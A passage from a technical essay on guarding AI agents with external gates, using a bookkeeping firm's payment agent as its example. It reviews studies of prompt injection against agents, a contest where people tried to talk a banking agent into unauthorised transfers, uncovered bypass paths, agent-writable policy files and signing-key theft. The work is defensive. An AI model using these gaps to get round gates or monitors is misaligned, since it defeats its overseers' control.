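Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the runtime's configuration files and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. In a test with OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime, the program accepted a locked-down configuration and rejected one with the overlapping tools enabled. The scan can catch an honest mistake if someone runs it after every change, but an intruder can turn the tools back on afterward.

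A stronger remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway and to keep the host's files out of its reach. Kodathala considers the credential broker stronger still, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secrets to use. That ranking depends on the type of harm. Without the bank's credentials, a built-in tool cannot pay anyone, but it could still post the clients' invoices on a public website that requires no password.

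Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested their own company's commercial credential vault, which keeps credentials outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding the credential, and searches of the environment variables and twelve common file locations found no secrets. All 16 security probes gave the expected result. But the code also reached three public websites that send back whatever they receive, so it could have sent other data out of the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues also note that an agent with no secret can still order a destructive operation that its connection permits.

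Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar change in a hosted service. In the earlier design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Now a proxy outside the sandbox fetches credentials from a vault and calls the external service. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but objected that this assumes there are things the model cannot do with a limited token. Code in the sandbox can still push changes to a Git repository without the agent handling the token, so a hijacked agent could presumably push harmful ones.

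Closing the network is a separate job. Khan proposes an external gate called SoundGate, whose guarantee explicitly depends on every action passing through it. The operating system's kernel enforces this condition for network traffic. The condition still depends on where the operator places the components, or on further operating system restrictions, for shared files and direct communication between local programs.

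Even a gate's designer can find it hard to know whether every path is closed. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the gate in the operating system's kernel, claimed to control all 123 paths from the agent to the system. A later count found 59 paths, of which the gate controlled 43, and the author withdrew the claim. The revised paper claims full coverage for the functions and tools that the runtime offers the agent, and discloses six system-call paths that are still open.

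Once the bookkeeping firm's bank accepts orders only from the gateway, a careless operator of the agent's machine can no longer cause an unauthorised payment. Protecting the clients' data also requires a network whose only exit is the gateway. The firm must now trust whoever sets up the bank's access rules and the network, instead of the machine's operator. This is an improvement if neither the agent nor anyone who breaks into its machine can change those settings.

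### What the tests measured

Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, and ran each scenario five times with different amounts of randomness. If a model made the dangerous call even once, Kodathala counted the scenario as an attempted attack. By this measure, the 14 fully evaluated models refused between 38 and 100 percent of the scenarios, and the most expensive of them refused only half. The fifteenth model completed only four scenarios because of its provider's rate limit, and refused one of them.

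With the gateway in place, no model got a dangerous call through. As the paper acknowledges, this follows directly from the rule, because Kodathala had set the caller's role to non-owner and reserved the dangerous tools for owners. More usefully, the gateway's decision did not vary with the model or the length of the text. Kodathala tested length separately by burying an instruction to leak data in a harmless log. One model refused when the log was about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) but attempted the leak at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts by the five models in that test.

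The best evidence for signing each message comes from the *Agents of Chaos* cases. Kodathala classified seven of the eleven as failures of identity or authorisation and two as resource exhaustion, and placed the other two outside the gateway's scope. The full set of rules blocked all nine cases in scope. A version without user identity, modelled on the Open Agent Passport, blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner also needs, such as a command line. Without user identity, a policy must either allow the tool for both people or block it for both.

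The comparison used Kodathala's reconstruction of the rival policy, not the original software. When six models were tested on the nine reconstructed cases, three of the cases produced no dangerous call from any model. The nine-to-four result therefore shows how the two sets of rules would decide the cases, not how many attacks each stopped in use.

Kodathala ran two models on AgentDojo's banking suite, using 20 pairs of user tasks and injections per condition. The gateway, which had a list of known payees, blocked seven attacker-directed calls, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered completion of attack-free tasks from 100 to 80 percent for both models. No attack succeeded with or without the gateway. Kodathala does not reconcile this with the seven blocked calls, which may not have been enough to achieve the attackers'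 full goals.

Only the payee list blocked calls here, because the injection acted under the user's own identity. Any gate with the same list, including one on the agent's machine, would have blocked the same calls.

Kodathala alone built the system, chose the scenarios and scored the cases. Other researchers can check the scoring against the released code and transcripts, but an independent team might have chosen scenarios that suited the gateway less well. None of the experiments compared this gateway with a gate inside the agent's process while an intruder controlled that process, so the benefit of a separate machine remains largely unmeasured. Kodathala names a comparison with in-process defences such as Progent as the next step.

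*Approve What, Exactly?*, by Kodathala and two colleagues, reports a similar gap. A trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine gave the same result as approval on a separate phone in 137 of 140 scenario comparisons. The simulated attacks never compromised the machine's display, so they did not test the phone's main advantage.

### Proving who asked

An intruder who takes over the gateway's host can allow any call, change the rules and use the stored secrets. Kodathala accepts that this defeats the design. The remaining questions are what somebody could detect afterwards and what the firm could prove to an outsider.

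The gateway keeps a hash-chained log, so a complete rewrite is detectable only if somebody has stored the latest hash elsewhere, for example in storage that forbids overwriting. Suppose the firm sends the latest hash to its auditor every midnight. An intruder who breaks in at noon can rewrite that morning's entries undetected, but any change to the previous day's entries will conflict with the auditor's copy of the hash. Sending the hash every hour would shorten the unprotected period but would not expose an entry that was false when the gateway wrote it. The gateway cannot set up this external storage, and if the operator forgets to, a rewritten log still passes its own integrity check.

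The gateway holds a copy of the owner's key, so a dishonest gate operator could invent an order for 4,000 euros and log it under the owner's name with a valid code. If the owner denied sending it, an outside auditor could not tell from the code who was telling the truth.

The gateway also issues a receipt for each accepted message, a QR code containing an HMAC. In Kodathala's tests, an average of 94 percent of these receipts still verified across eight conditions, including compression, cropping and screenshots. None of 25 forgeries made with a wrong key passed, but this test covers only outsiders, because the gateway has the right key.

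With public-key signatures, each user would keep a private key and the gateway would store only the matching public key. A compromised gateway could still release a payment that nobody had requested, but it could not forge the owner's signature on a request for it. Kodathala chose the shared key because it is faster and easier to manage, but recommends public-key signatures where users need proof against the operator.

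*Approve What, Exactly?* uses public-key signatures. A passkey on the user's phone signs a fingerprint of the exact action, which also closes the gap between the signed message and the tool call. In a formal model of the protocol, replacing the passkey with a shared key removed only the ability to prove an approval to a third party. Each approval was still tied to its action, usable only once and independent of the agent. A firm that trusts its own gateway therefore loses little by using a shared key, but a client in a dispute with the firm would need the public-key version. The newer design still requires trusting the gateway's host to enforce the decision. Kodathala and colleagues also reviewed ten agent runtimes and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify, based on their reading of the programming interfaces.

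## When the policy itself is wrong (the Open Agent Passport test)

A gate that runs on its own machine still enforces whatever rules it is given. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest that shows how much depends on those rules. The same gate, the Open Agent Passport, guarded the same AI banking agent under both a lax policy and a strict one. Kodathala had used this gate as the model for a rival without user identity. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate and runs the contest.

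### How the gate decides

A passport is a signed document that names an agent, lists its capabilities and sets limits, such as 5,000 dollars per transaction. Separate rule sets, called policy packs, cover each kind of action. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software that runs the agent pauses and asks the gate, which makes five checks in order:

1. The passport is active.
2. The passport lists the capability that the call needs.
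3. A policy pack exists for that capability.
4. The passport meets the level of identity verification that the pack requires.
5. No rule in the pack forbids the call, for example because the amount exceeds the limit.

The gate refuses the call at the first failed check and allows it if every check passes. Either way, it signs a record of the decision. It doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same passport and rules always gets the same decision.

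Uchibeke states three trust assumptions: the agent's software calls the gate, the gate evaluates rules as specified, and the signing keys are safe. None of them covers the policy author, although the gate's answer depends on what that person wrote. The signature on the passport shows only that nobody has altered the limits since the issuer signed them, not that the limits are sensible.

### The contest

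Participants tried to talk the banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026, they had produced 4,437 gate decisions in 1,151 sessions. The contest had five tiers. Tier 1 used a permissive policy that accepted any recipient and set high limits, while Tier 5 used a restrictive policy and offered a $5,000 prize, which nobody had won.

| | Tier 1 (permissive) | Tier 5 (restrictive) |
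|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Gate decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Refusals by the gate | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

In 202 of the Tier 1 attempts, the model never proposed a transfer, so there was nothing for the gate to check. When the model did propose one, the gate allowed it 581 times out of 586. The other seven successes date from before the gate was fully connected. Uchibeke presents 74.6 percent as the success rate when the model was the main defence, but it is also the success rate against a gate that correctly enforced a bad policy.

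Zero successes in 879 attempts does not mean that the chance of success is zero. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of 879 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^879. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034

On that assumption, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.34 percent, or one attempt in 294.

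The attempts were probably not independent, since one person could try many times and different people may have tried the same tricks. The gate is deterministic, so repeating a refused request provides no new information. If the 879 attempts contained only 50 different approaches, a number chosen for illustration, the same formula would give an upper bound of 5.8 percent. Uchibeke also notes that participants mostly tried social engineering rather than technical attacks on the gate, so neither bound applies to a capable intruder.

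The comparison between the two tiers is also doubtful. Participants chose their own tiers, and Tier 5 attracted more persistent attackers. That difference should have made success at Tier 5 more likely, so it cannot explain why no attack succeeded there. A bigger problem is that the paper contradicts itself about the Tier 5 policy, which has no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars in one place but permits transfers to listed recipients within set limits in another. Under the first description, any working gate would block every transfer, so no attack could succeed.

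The refusal counts do not settle the question. Across all tiers, the gate refused 2,419 requests, 1,453 of them because the passport lacked the capability. Only 508 refusals happened outside Tier 5, so at least 945 of the Tier 5 refusals were for a missing capability, which the gate checks before the recipient or the amount. But at least 308 Tier 5 refusals had some cause other than a missing capability or a malformed request, which should not happen with a passport that has no capabilities.

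Uchibeke does not report how many legitimate payments the strict policy allowed. An agent with no connection to the bank would match the Tier 5 score. The contest is good evidence that the policy determined the outcome, but it doesn't show that a policy this safe can also be useful.

### A rule that allows too much

If the bookkeeping firm let the agent pay any account up to 5,000 euros because the list of approved suppliers was tedious to maintain, its policy would resemble the Tier 1 policy. A payment to a thief would pass with a valid signature and an accurate log entry. A bookkeeper could still find the payment by comparing the log with the invoices.

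The log is weaker as proof because Uchibeke's definition of a log entry omits the policy version. An entry contains the agent, the tool, its parameters, the decision, the time and a signature. If an intruder loosened the policy for an hour, made a payment and then restored the policy, an auditor would find an allowed payment that the current policy forbids. The auditor could not tell from the entry alone whether the gate had malfunctioned, an intruder had changed the rules, or the policy author had made a mistake and quietly corrected it.

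### A condition that nobody wrote down

A policy can be strict about everything it mentions and still omit something important. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the InjecAgent group) tested such an omission with Edge Skillguard, a gate for agents that control locks, sirens and cameras.

The policy for unlocking a front door has seven conditions. Four concern who issued a lease (a temporary permission from a supervising agent), who holds it, what it covers and whether it is still current. Two more require that a phone, camera or button has detected a resident within the last 30 seconds. The last requires that the house not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

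The researchers sent the gate 60 unauthorised and 60 authorised requests. With the full policy, it admitted all of the authorised requests and none of the unauthorised ones. With only the four lease conditions, it admitted 24 unauthorised requests, which were all those with missing or outdated evidence that a resident was present. That count depends on how many such requests the researchers included, so it does not estimate how often an omission from the policy would matter in practice.

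The shortened policy still admitted all 60 authorised requests. A firm that checks only whether normal work goes through would therefore notice no difference between the two policies.

More thorough testing can miss the omission too. In a larger experiment, a program generated requests that violated each condition in five policies, and Edge Skillguard refused all 682. But if nobody had written the condition about residents, the program would not have tested it. So Zhan and colleagues claim only that the gate enforces the declared policy, not that the policy is complete.

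Sometimes a policy's author does state the condition, but the gate cannot apply it. The example passport in Uchibeke's paper has a daily cap of $25,000, but version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call separately and cannot add up transfers. Six transfers of $5,000 could pass on one day, for a total of $30,000. The specification also lets a passport require a person's approval, but the reference software did not yet implement this. Someone reading the passport could easily believe both protections were working.

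### A policy written by the wrong party

Many coding agents read settings from the project folder they work in. These settings can determine which commands run without the user's approval, which tool servers the agent starts and which scripts run automatically. Keeping the settings with the code lets a team share them, but it also lets anyone who can change the folder change the policy. That may include a colleague, a stranger whose project the user has downloaded, or the agent itself.

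An attacker can then inject two instructions, the first to edit the settings and the second to take an action that the new settings allow. The gate applies the rules correctly to that action, so examining its decision would reveal no fault.

Zhan and colleagues cite a Check Point Research report on two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. The report links one, CVE-2025-59536, to remote code execution, in which an outsider's project file could run programs on the user's machine. The other, CVE-2026-21852, let a project file send out access tokens before the user had agreed to trust the project.

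CVE-2025-54136 was a vulnerability in the code editor Cursor. Once a user had approved a project's tool server, anyone able to edit its configuration file could replace the approved command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking again. Cursor was then running under a policy the user had not approved.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* excludes from its guarantee any policy that lets an agent modify the policy. A firm could write such a policy by accident. If its list of approved suppliers is a spreadsheet in the agent's working folder, a rule that lets the agent edit files in that folder also lets it approve suppliers.

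The obvious remedy is to keep the policy where the agent cannot write to it. Edge Skillguard does this but relies on the host system to enforce the write protection, so the person who configures the host must still be trusted. If a team wants settings in the project folder, the gate can accept only settings that add restrictions. It can also tie each approval to a fingerprint of the file, so any later change requires a new approval.

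### How often policies contain errors

Several studies from 2026 measured errors in policies that language models wrote. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) covers 714 English sentences that a model turned into 1,148 formal rules. The researchers found errors in 31 sentences, or 4.3 percent, and minor problems in another 133. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a policy of 20 such sentences would have a 59 percent chance of containing at least one error.

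The study's automatic check translates the rules back into English and compares them with the original sentences. It flagged 75 sentences, including 26 of the 31 with errors. If a reviewer corrected those 26, the chance of an error in a 20-sentence policy would fall to about 13 percent.

Error rates are much higher on some other tasks. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model working directly from the requirements got fewer than one in six of 372 policies fully right. Most often it produced no usable policy, which somebody would notice, but omissions are harder to spot. In a set of 77 cases where the model produced a policy, eight required rules that forbid something, and the model wrote those rules completely in only three. A method that split the work into steps succeeded in seven of the eight. These samples are very small, but the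 errors are the same kind as the missing condition about residents.

*Reparo* (2026) suggests that models write less accurate policies when decisions depend on more conditions. Models wrote policies for existing software in three policy languages, and the researchers compared the policies' decisions with independently generated answers. Agreement was at least 98.2 percent in OpenFGA, where most test cases depended on no more than one condition. Agreement was between 76.3 and 80.2 percent in Rego, where more than a third of the cases depended on six or more. Some disagreements may come from errors in the expected answers rather than in the policies. *AutoCedar* (2026) reduces a related risk by deriving its expected decisions from existing annotations of the requirements, without consulting the output of the systems under test, but it still depends on those annotations being correct.

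Models did better when they had clearly structured rules to translate and a program checked the result. Six model configurations each translated five sets of rules for Edge Skillguard, and 28 of the 30 policies passed on the first attempt. In the other two, the model left out a mandatory lease condition. The program caught the omission by checking against a list of required conditions, and the model corrected both policies after one error message. One of these models, Mistral Small, translated all five sets correctly, but when it applied the front-door rules to requests itself, it unlocked the door in 88.3 percent of unauthorised cases. These results support using such a model to draft rules for checking, but not to decide which requests to allow.

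People also make mistakes when they write policies. Suresh and Gao found defects in two of their own AgentCap policies, although two examples do not provide an error rate. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

### Checking a policy before use

When a policy starts as English text, someone can compare the formal rules with the original. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends checking that at least one rule represents each requirement (coverage) and that each rule has a basis in the text (faithfulness). The coverage check can catch a condition that the translator dropped, but neither check can catch a condition that the English text never mentioned, so the text's author must still be trusted.

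AgentCap's analyser checks for conflicts within the policy. For the customer-service policy, it examined all 28 pairs of capabilities and found that the rules prohibited six. It found no way to hold both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. After Suresh and Gao corrected the defect in their banking policy, the analyser confirmed that all six declared workflows could finish.

These results depend on the workflows and labels that the author supplied. If the author omits a workflow, the analyser cannot report that the policy blocks it. If the author does not label a customer file as sensitive, the analyser has no basis for flagging an agent that can read the file and send e-mail.

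Tether goes further by proving that a policy can never lead to a specified bad state. It runs each of the agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. Every file has a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. When a command copies a file, the label goes with the data, so an agent cannot evade the rules by copying an inventory into a harmless-looking report and uploading the report.

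The agent's working memory also has a label, set by the most confidential data it has taken in. Suppose the bad state is one in which this label is Secret. The proof that the agent can never reach it uses induction on the number of actions:

- At the start, the label is below Secret.
- Suppose it is still below Secret after n actions. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can raise it, and the policy refuses both when the source has the label Secret.
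- The label is therefore still below Secret after n + 1 actions, and so after any number of actions.

A language model drafts the proofs. Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verifies them, so nobody has to trust the model. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such properties, or invariants, for a policy with 24 rules. In tests, the policy stopped all 344 attacks whose actions Tether could model, but Tether wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. The researchers had repeatedly revised the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so a firm that writes a policy for unfamiliar tasks should expect worse results.

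The proof relies on labels that somebody assigned. If nobody labels a client's payroll file Secret, the theorem remains true and the agent may read the file. The proof also doesn't protect against harms that nobody stated as bad states. The bookkeeping firm could prove that its agent pays only accounts on the approved list, and the agent could still pay the same invoice twice.

The proof also assumes that Tether correctly identifies what each command does. Sistla and colleagues had another agent attack the system, and that agent exploited gaps in the tracing, including a failure to track hard links (additional names for the same file). As the researchers fixed the gaps over three versions, the attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero. None of the fixes required a change to the policy's logic, so a proof about the policy could not have revealed the gaps.

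### Limiting who may loosen a policy

Firms need to change their rules often, so requiring the owner to approve every change would be impractical. One solution is to let others add restrictions but not remove them. Edge Skillguard automatically accepts a revision only if the old policy allowed everything the new one allows. In a test, models wrote 12 tighter and 12 looser versions of the front-door policy on request. Its gate accepted all the tighter versions and rejected all the looser ones, which would have needed the owner's approval.

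Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose a standing division between two policies. The root policy sets the basic limits, and the operational policy covers daily work. An action needs permission from both, so the system can allow only actions in the overlap:

allowed actions = (allowed by the root policy) ∩ (allowed by the operational policy)

Each policy can also require evidence, such as an invoice or an approval. The operational policy may add evidence requirements but may not remove, weaken or reinterpret those in the root policy. Evidence that is missing, expired or contradictory does not satisfy a requirement.

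For the bookkeeping firm, the owner's root policy might set a limit of 500 euros and require an invoice. The office manager's operational policy might lower the limit to 300 euros and also require a delivery note. An attacker who takes over the operational policy can raise the limit back to 500 euros and remove the delivery note requirement, but the invoice requirement remains. The attacker can also tighten the rules until the firm can't pay anyone. Edge Skillguard's check has the same weakness, because a rule that blocks everything is a valid tightening.

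If the owner mistakenly writes 5,000 euros in the root policy, the manager's 300-euro limit contains the mistake only while the manager keeps that limit. If the owner forgets to require an invoice, none will be required unless the manager adds that rule. A compromised root policy is worse, because an attacker who controls it can remove all the owner's limits, leaving only those the manager set. The root policy's author must therefore be trusted as much as the author of a single policy would be, although the owner can keep the root policy short, change it rarely, and review each change carefully.

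Wu and colleagues' design binds each decision record to the exact action, the policy versions and the evidence behind the decision. An auditor with those inputs can repeat the decision and see whether the gate departed from its rules or followed a bad one. In their test with a money-transfer profile, all 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks produced the specified result. They do not claim that such a record shows the evidence was true or that the policy expressed what its author wanted.

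## When the signing key is stolen (the Agent Control Protocol)

A sound policy protects the bookkeeping firm only while nobody else can sign in its name. A thief who copies the signing key can sign payments that the gate never checks, and so doesn't need to loosen the 500-euro limit. AgentCap and the Open Agent Passport assume that their keys are safe. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft standard for organisations whose agents act on one another's systems, also describes what happens when a key is stolen.

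### From the root key to the payment

Under the protocol (ACP), each institution has a root key and keeps the private half in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it. A registry publishes the matching public key under the institution's name, so a bank can check the institution's signatures without access to the institution's systems.

The firm lets its agent pay suppliers by signing a capability token that names the agent, the permitted action, the account and an expiry time. For each request, the receiving system sends a random challenge valid for 30 seconds, and the agent must use its private key to sign both the challenge and a fingerprint of the request. Someone who copies the token without the key therefore cannot use it.

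The gate then computes a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the type of action, the resource, the circumstances and the agent's recent behaviour. By default, it approves requests that score up to 39, holds those from 40 to 69 for a person to review, and refuses the rest. After three refusals within ten minutes, it temporarily blocks the agent. For an approved payment, the gate issues a short-lived execution token that works once, for that payment only. The bank reports back when it has used the token. The gate records each step, including refusals, in a signed, hash-chained ledger.

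The same root key signs the tokens, the ledger entries and the gate's replies, so whoever steals it can forge both a permission and the record of that permission. The thief can also skip most of the chain by signing an execution token and presenting it directly to the bank. The single-use rule only stops the thief from presenting the same token twice, and the thief can sign new ones.

### What ACP assumes about keys

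Before the bank can look up the firm's key, it needs the registry's public key. ACP assumes that the bank receives this key over an authentic channel, such as an in-person meeting. Anyone who substitutes a different key can pose as the registry and present any key as the firm's. Fernandez offers no cryptographic guarantee in that case, but points out that the bank has to receive the registry's key securely only once, at an event it can audit.

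The second assumption concerns the time between the theft of a key and its revocation, when nobody can tell the thief's tokens and ledger entries from real ones. An Ed25519 signature depends only on the message and the private key, so if the firm and the thief sign the same token, they produce the same 64 bytes.

ACP judges a token's validity at the time of use, not the time of issue. Once the bank learns of the revocation, it refuses every token signed with the old key, including any the thief signed earlier and saved. If the bank went by the date of issue, the thief could defeat the revocation by backdating new tokens. The rule also stops the firm's own unexpired tokens, so its agents need new ones signed with a new key. But it cannot reverse a transfer the bank has already completed, and Fernandez calls the window an "irrecoverable exposure interval".

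Revocation also damages the firm's evidence. ACP treats everything signed with a revoked key as invalid, including genuine ledger entries from before the theft, because a thief could now produce the same signatures. Entries covered by a hash that an auditor stored before the theft remain good evidence. The firm cannot prove that it did not sign the payments inside the window. A dishonest firm could exploit this uncertainty by blaming a thief for a payment it made and now regrets.

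Finally, ACP assumes that the authority behind the registry is reachable and uncompromised, because only this authority can revoke a root key. A thief who takes it offline can keep using the stolen key for longer. The bank could refuse payments whenever it has no recent confirmation that the key is still good, but then every registry outage would stop the firm's genuine payments. The registry's operator is therefore part of the trusted computing base. It could withhold a revocation if compromised, or revoke the wrong firm's key by mistake.

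None of the paper's 14 experiments involves a stolen root key, so these claims rest on argument. The argument about the window is strong because it follows from how signatures work.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose the firm notices the theft after 6 hours, and its revocation takes another 10 minutes to reach the bank. Suppose also that the bank accepts at most 20 payments an hour from this account, spread evenly, and at most 500 euros per payment. Let r be the number of payments per hour, D the time until the firm detects the theft and requests revocation, P the time the revocation takes to reach the bank, and m the maximum payment. The loss is then at most about

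r × (D + P) × m

The window lasts 6⅙ hours, which allows 20 × 6⅙ ≈ 123 payments, for a loss of 61,500 euros.

This calculation assumes the payments are spread evenly. If the bank instead resets its payment counter at the start of each clock hour, the thief could make 20 payments in each of the eight clock hours that fall at least partly between 12:55 and 19:05. The total would be 160 payments, or 80,000 euros.

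The calculation is valid only if the thief cannot change r or m. ACP's payments extension puts the maximum amount inside the token, which works well against a hijacked agent. But a thief with the root key writes the token, and can set the maximum to five million euros instead of 500. The gate's risk score doesn't help if the thief signs execution tokens directly.

The limits therefore protect the firm only if the bank enforces them from its own settings. They still fail if the bank lets the firm raise them with an order signed by the same key, because the thief would send that order first. Changing them should require separate authorization, such as a visit to the branch. Without an independent limit, the thief can take everything in the account.

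ACP allows such limits. When an agent from one organisation acts on another's systems, the receiving organisation evaluates the execution token using its own risk policy and ledger, neither of which depends on the sender's key. But a bank that used ACP's risk score for such limits would have another problem, because the score counts each agent's behaviour separately.

### Why limits per agent fail

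Fernandez tested what happens when several agents make the same kind of transfer from a shared account. Each transfer started with a risk score of 35, just low enough for approval. For this experiment, the gate added 15 points if the agent had already made two such requests in the past five minutes, and another 20 if it had made more than two in the past minute. An agent's first two requests scored 35, and the gate approved them. It held the third, which scored 50, for a person and refused the fourth, which scored 70.

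Groups of one, two, three and five agents all followed this pattern, with N agents obtaining exactly 2N approved transfers before the gate stopped them. Fernandez presents the result as a strength, because cooperating agents gain no more than the sum of their individual allowances. But this limits the total only if the number of agents is fixed, and a thief who can register new agents can increase it. With 62 agents, the thief could make all 123 payments in the example. With 1,000 agents and no separate limit at the bank, the thief could make 2,000 payments totalling a million euros, possibly long before anyone noticed the theft.

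Whether the thief can register agents depends on what the registration system accepts. An agent's identifier in ACP is a fingerprint of its public key, so anyone can generate as many identifiers as they like. If a signature from the root key is enough to register them, the per-agent limit does not cap the total loss. If registration needs a separate credential, the thief can use only existing agents, and would also need their private keys to answer the bank's challenges.

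Even a fixed N may give less protection than the formula suggests, because 2N counts only the transfers made in a burst. The two counters cover only the last minute and the last five minutes. By those rules, one agent could make two transfers every five minutes, or 24 an hour, without raising its score. Another part of the score penalises unusual frequency and might stop this, but the experiment did not test slow requests.

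Fernandez acknowledges that the protocol does not correlate behaviour across agents and proposes adding up refusals for each resource. That would catch agents that keep trying after the gate refuses them, but not a thief whose agents each stop after two approvals, because those agents are never refused. A limit on the total paid from the account would catch them, however many there are.

### The Microsoft key

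In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the e-mail of senior US officials. The attack was on ordinary cloud systems and involved no AI agent, but the stolen key had the same function as ACP's root key, because systems accepted whatever it signed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private body that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government, reconstructs the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board links the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China.

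Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and after a large outage linked to this procedure in 2021, it stopped replacing them altogether. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key was therefore still valid in 2023.

Because of a second error, the key worked on more than the consumer mailboxes it was meant for. Microsoft had begun listing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place without adequately updating the software that had to distinguish them, so the enterprise mail system also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. This gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

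The intruders entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone, and revoking the key could not undo the exposure of what they had already read.

The State Department, a customer, noticed the theft before Microsoft did. Its security team saw unusual activity on 15 June 2023, and the next day a detection rule the team had written raised several alerts. The rule looked for unusual access in a log of who had opened which mailbox items. At the time, Microsoft provided this log only to customers with a premium licence. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. The mail system accepted their forged tokens as valid, but the log still recorded what they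 did with them.

The earliest known access was on 15 May, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, so the window lasted at least 40 days. For the first 32 of those days, until the State Department reported its findings on 16 June, Microsoft did not know anything was wrong. Microsoft also had to clear stored data from several other systems so that credentials derived from the key would stop working. This clean-up is part of P in the loss bound, because a revocation protects a system only once that system acts on it.

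After Microsoft's own systems stopped signing with the old key, investigators could treat every new use of it as hostile, which helped them trace the intruders. This would not help a firm tell genuine past payments from forged ones if its own gate had been signing with the stolen key throughout the window.

The true window may have been much longer than 40 days. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it said the key had probably been taken from a file saved when a system crashed, but it later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. A firm in that position cannot tell which old signatures to distrust, or be sure that its replacement key is safe from the same method.

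### What each countermeasure reduces

The bookkeeping example shows how much various measures would matter. Its figures assume that the bank enforces limits on each account of 20 evenly spaced payments an hour and 500 euros per payment.

| Situation | Window | Payments | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 hours 10 minutes | 123 | €61,500 |
| Revocation reaches the bank in 1 minute | 6 hours 1 minute | 120 | €60,000 |
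| Nobody notices, but the firm replaces the key every 30 days, with a 7-day overlap | 37 days | 17,760 | €8,880,000 |
| The stolen key controls ten such accounts | 6 hours 10 minutes | 1,230 | €615,000 |
| The firm checks payments against an independent record every 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 8 | €4,000 |

Short token lifetimes help least against theft of the signing key. They limit the damage from a stolen token, but a thief with the key can sign a new token for every payment. They can reduce P where a system exchanges a token for a login session, because a short session soon forces the system to check the key again. This makes little difference when detection takes hours, as the second row shows.

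Rotation, the regular replacement of keys, limits D + P when nobody notices the theft. It would have made a great difference at Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that if the company had kept rotating its keys, or even had an alert about ageing ones, the 2016 key would have been invalid by 2023. But rotation alone still allows a very large loss in the example, and it adds little if the firm detects the theft within hours. A thief who still has access to where the firm stores its keys may also copy the new one.

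ACP's normal rotation keeps the old key valid for up to seven days so that existing tokens continue to work. If the firm used this procedure after a theft, the thief could make another 3,360 payments, worth 1.68 million euros. ACP also has an emergency procedure with no overlap between the old and new keys, so the firm's staff must know which one to use. The emergency procedure interrupts the firm's own payments, so staff may be tempted to wait until they are certain the key was stolen. Microsoft stopped rotating keys after an outage, which shows how strong the pressure to avoid interruptions can be.

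Narrowing a key's scope reduces the number of accounts to which the bound applies, and can also lower r and m. If the firm used a separate key for each of its ten accounts, the theft of one key would expose 61,500 euros instead of 615,000. This works only if the bank enforces the division. Microsoft had separate consumer and enterprise keys, but the division failed because the mail system did not check it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that without that flaw, the intrusion would not have reached any enterprise customer. ACP could also split its root key into one key for tokens and one for the ledger, so that a thief who stole the token key could no longer sign false ledger entries.

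Splitting one key among several holders makes theft less likely but does not change the bound once a thief has enough shares to sign.

An independent record of issued tokens can reduce the loss most. In the simplest version, the gate enters each token in a database that can't be changed with the signing key, and the firm regularly compares the bank's payments with it. A payment without a matching entry reveals the theft, so D falls to the interval between checks. In a stricter version, the bank looks up each token before paying and refuses any that is missing, so a thief with only the key can't make any payments. AID-Guard's server-side record has this purpose.

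In the stricter version, the bank can no longer verify a token with only a public key, which is one of ACP's main conveniences. It has to contact the database for every payment, so a database outage stops all payments. The database's operator also becomes a trusted party. As with AID-Guard, the record doesn't help if an intruder takes over the gate.

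## When an uncopied key signs the wrong thing (hardware keystores and the Bybit theft)

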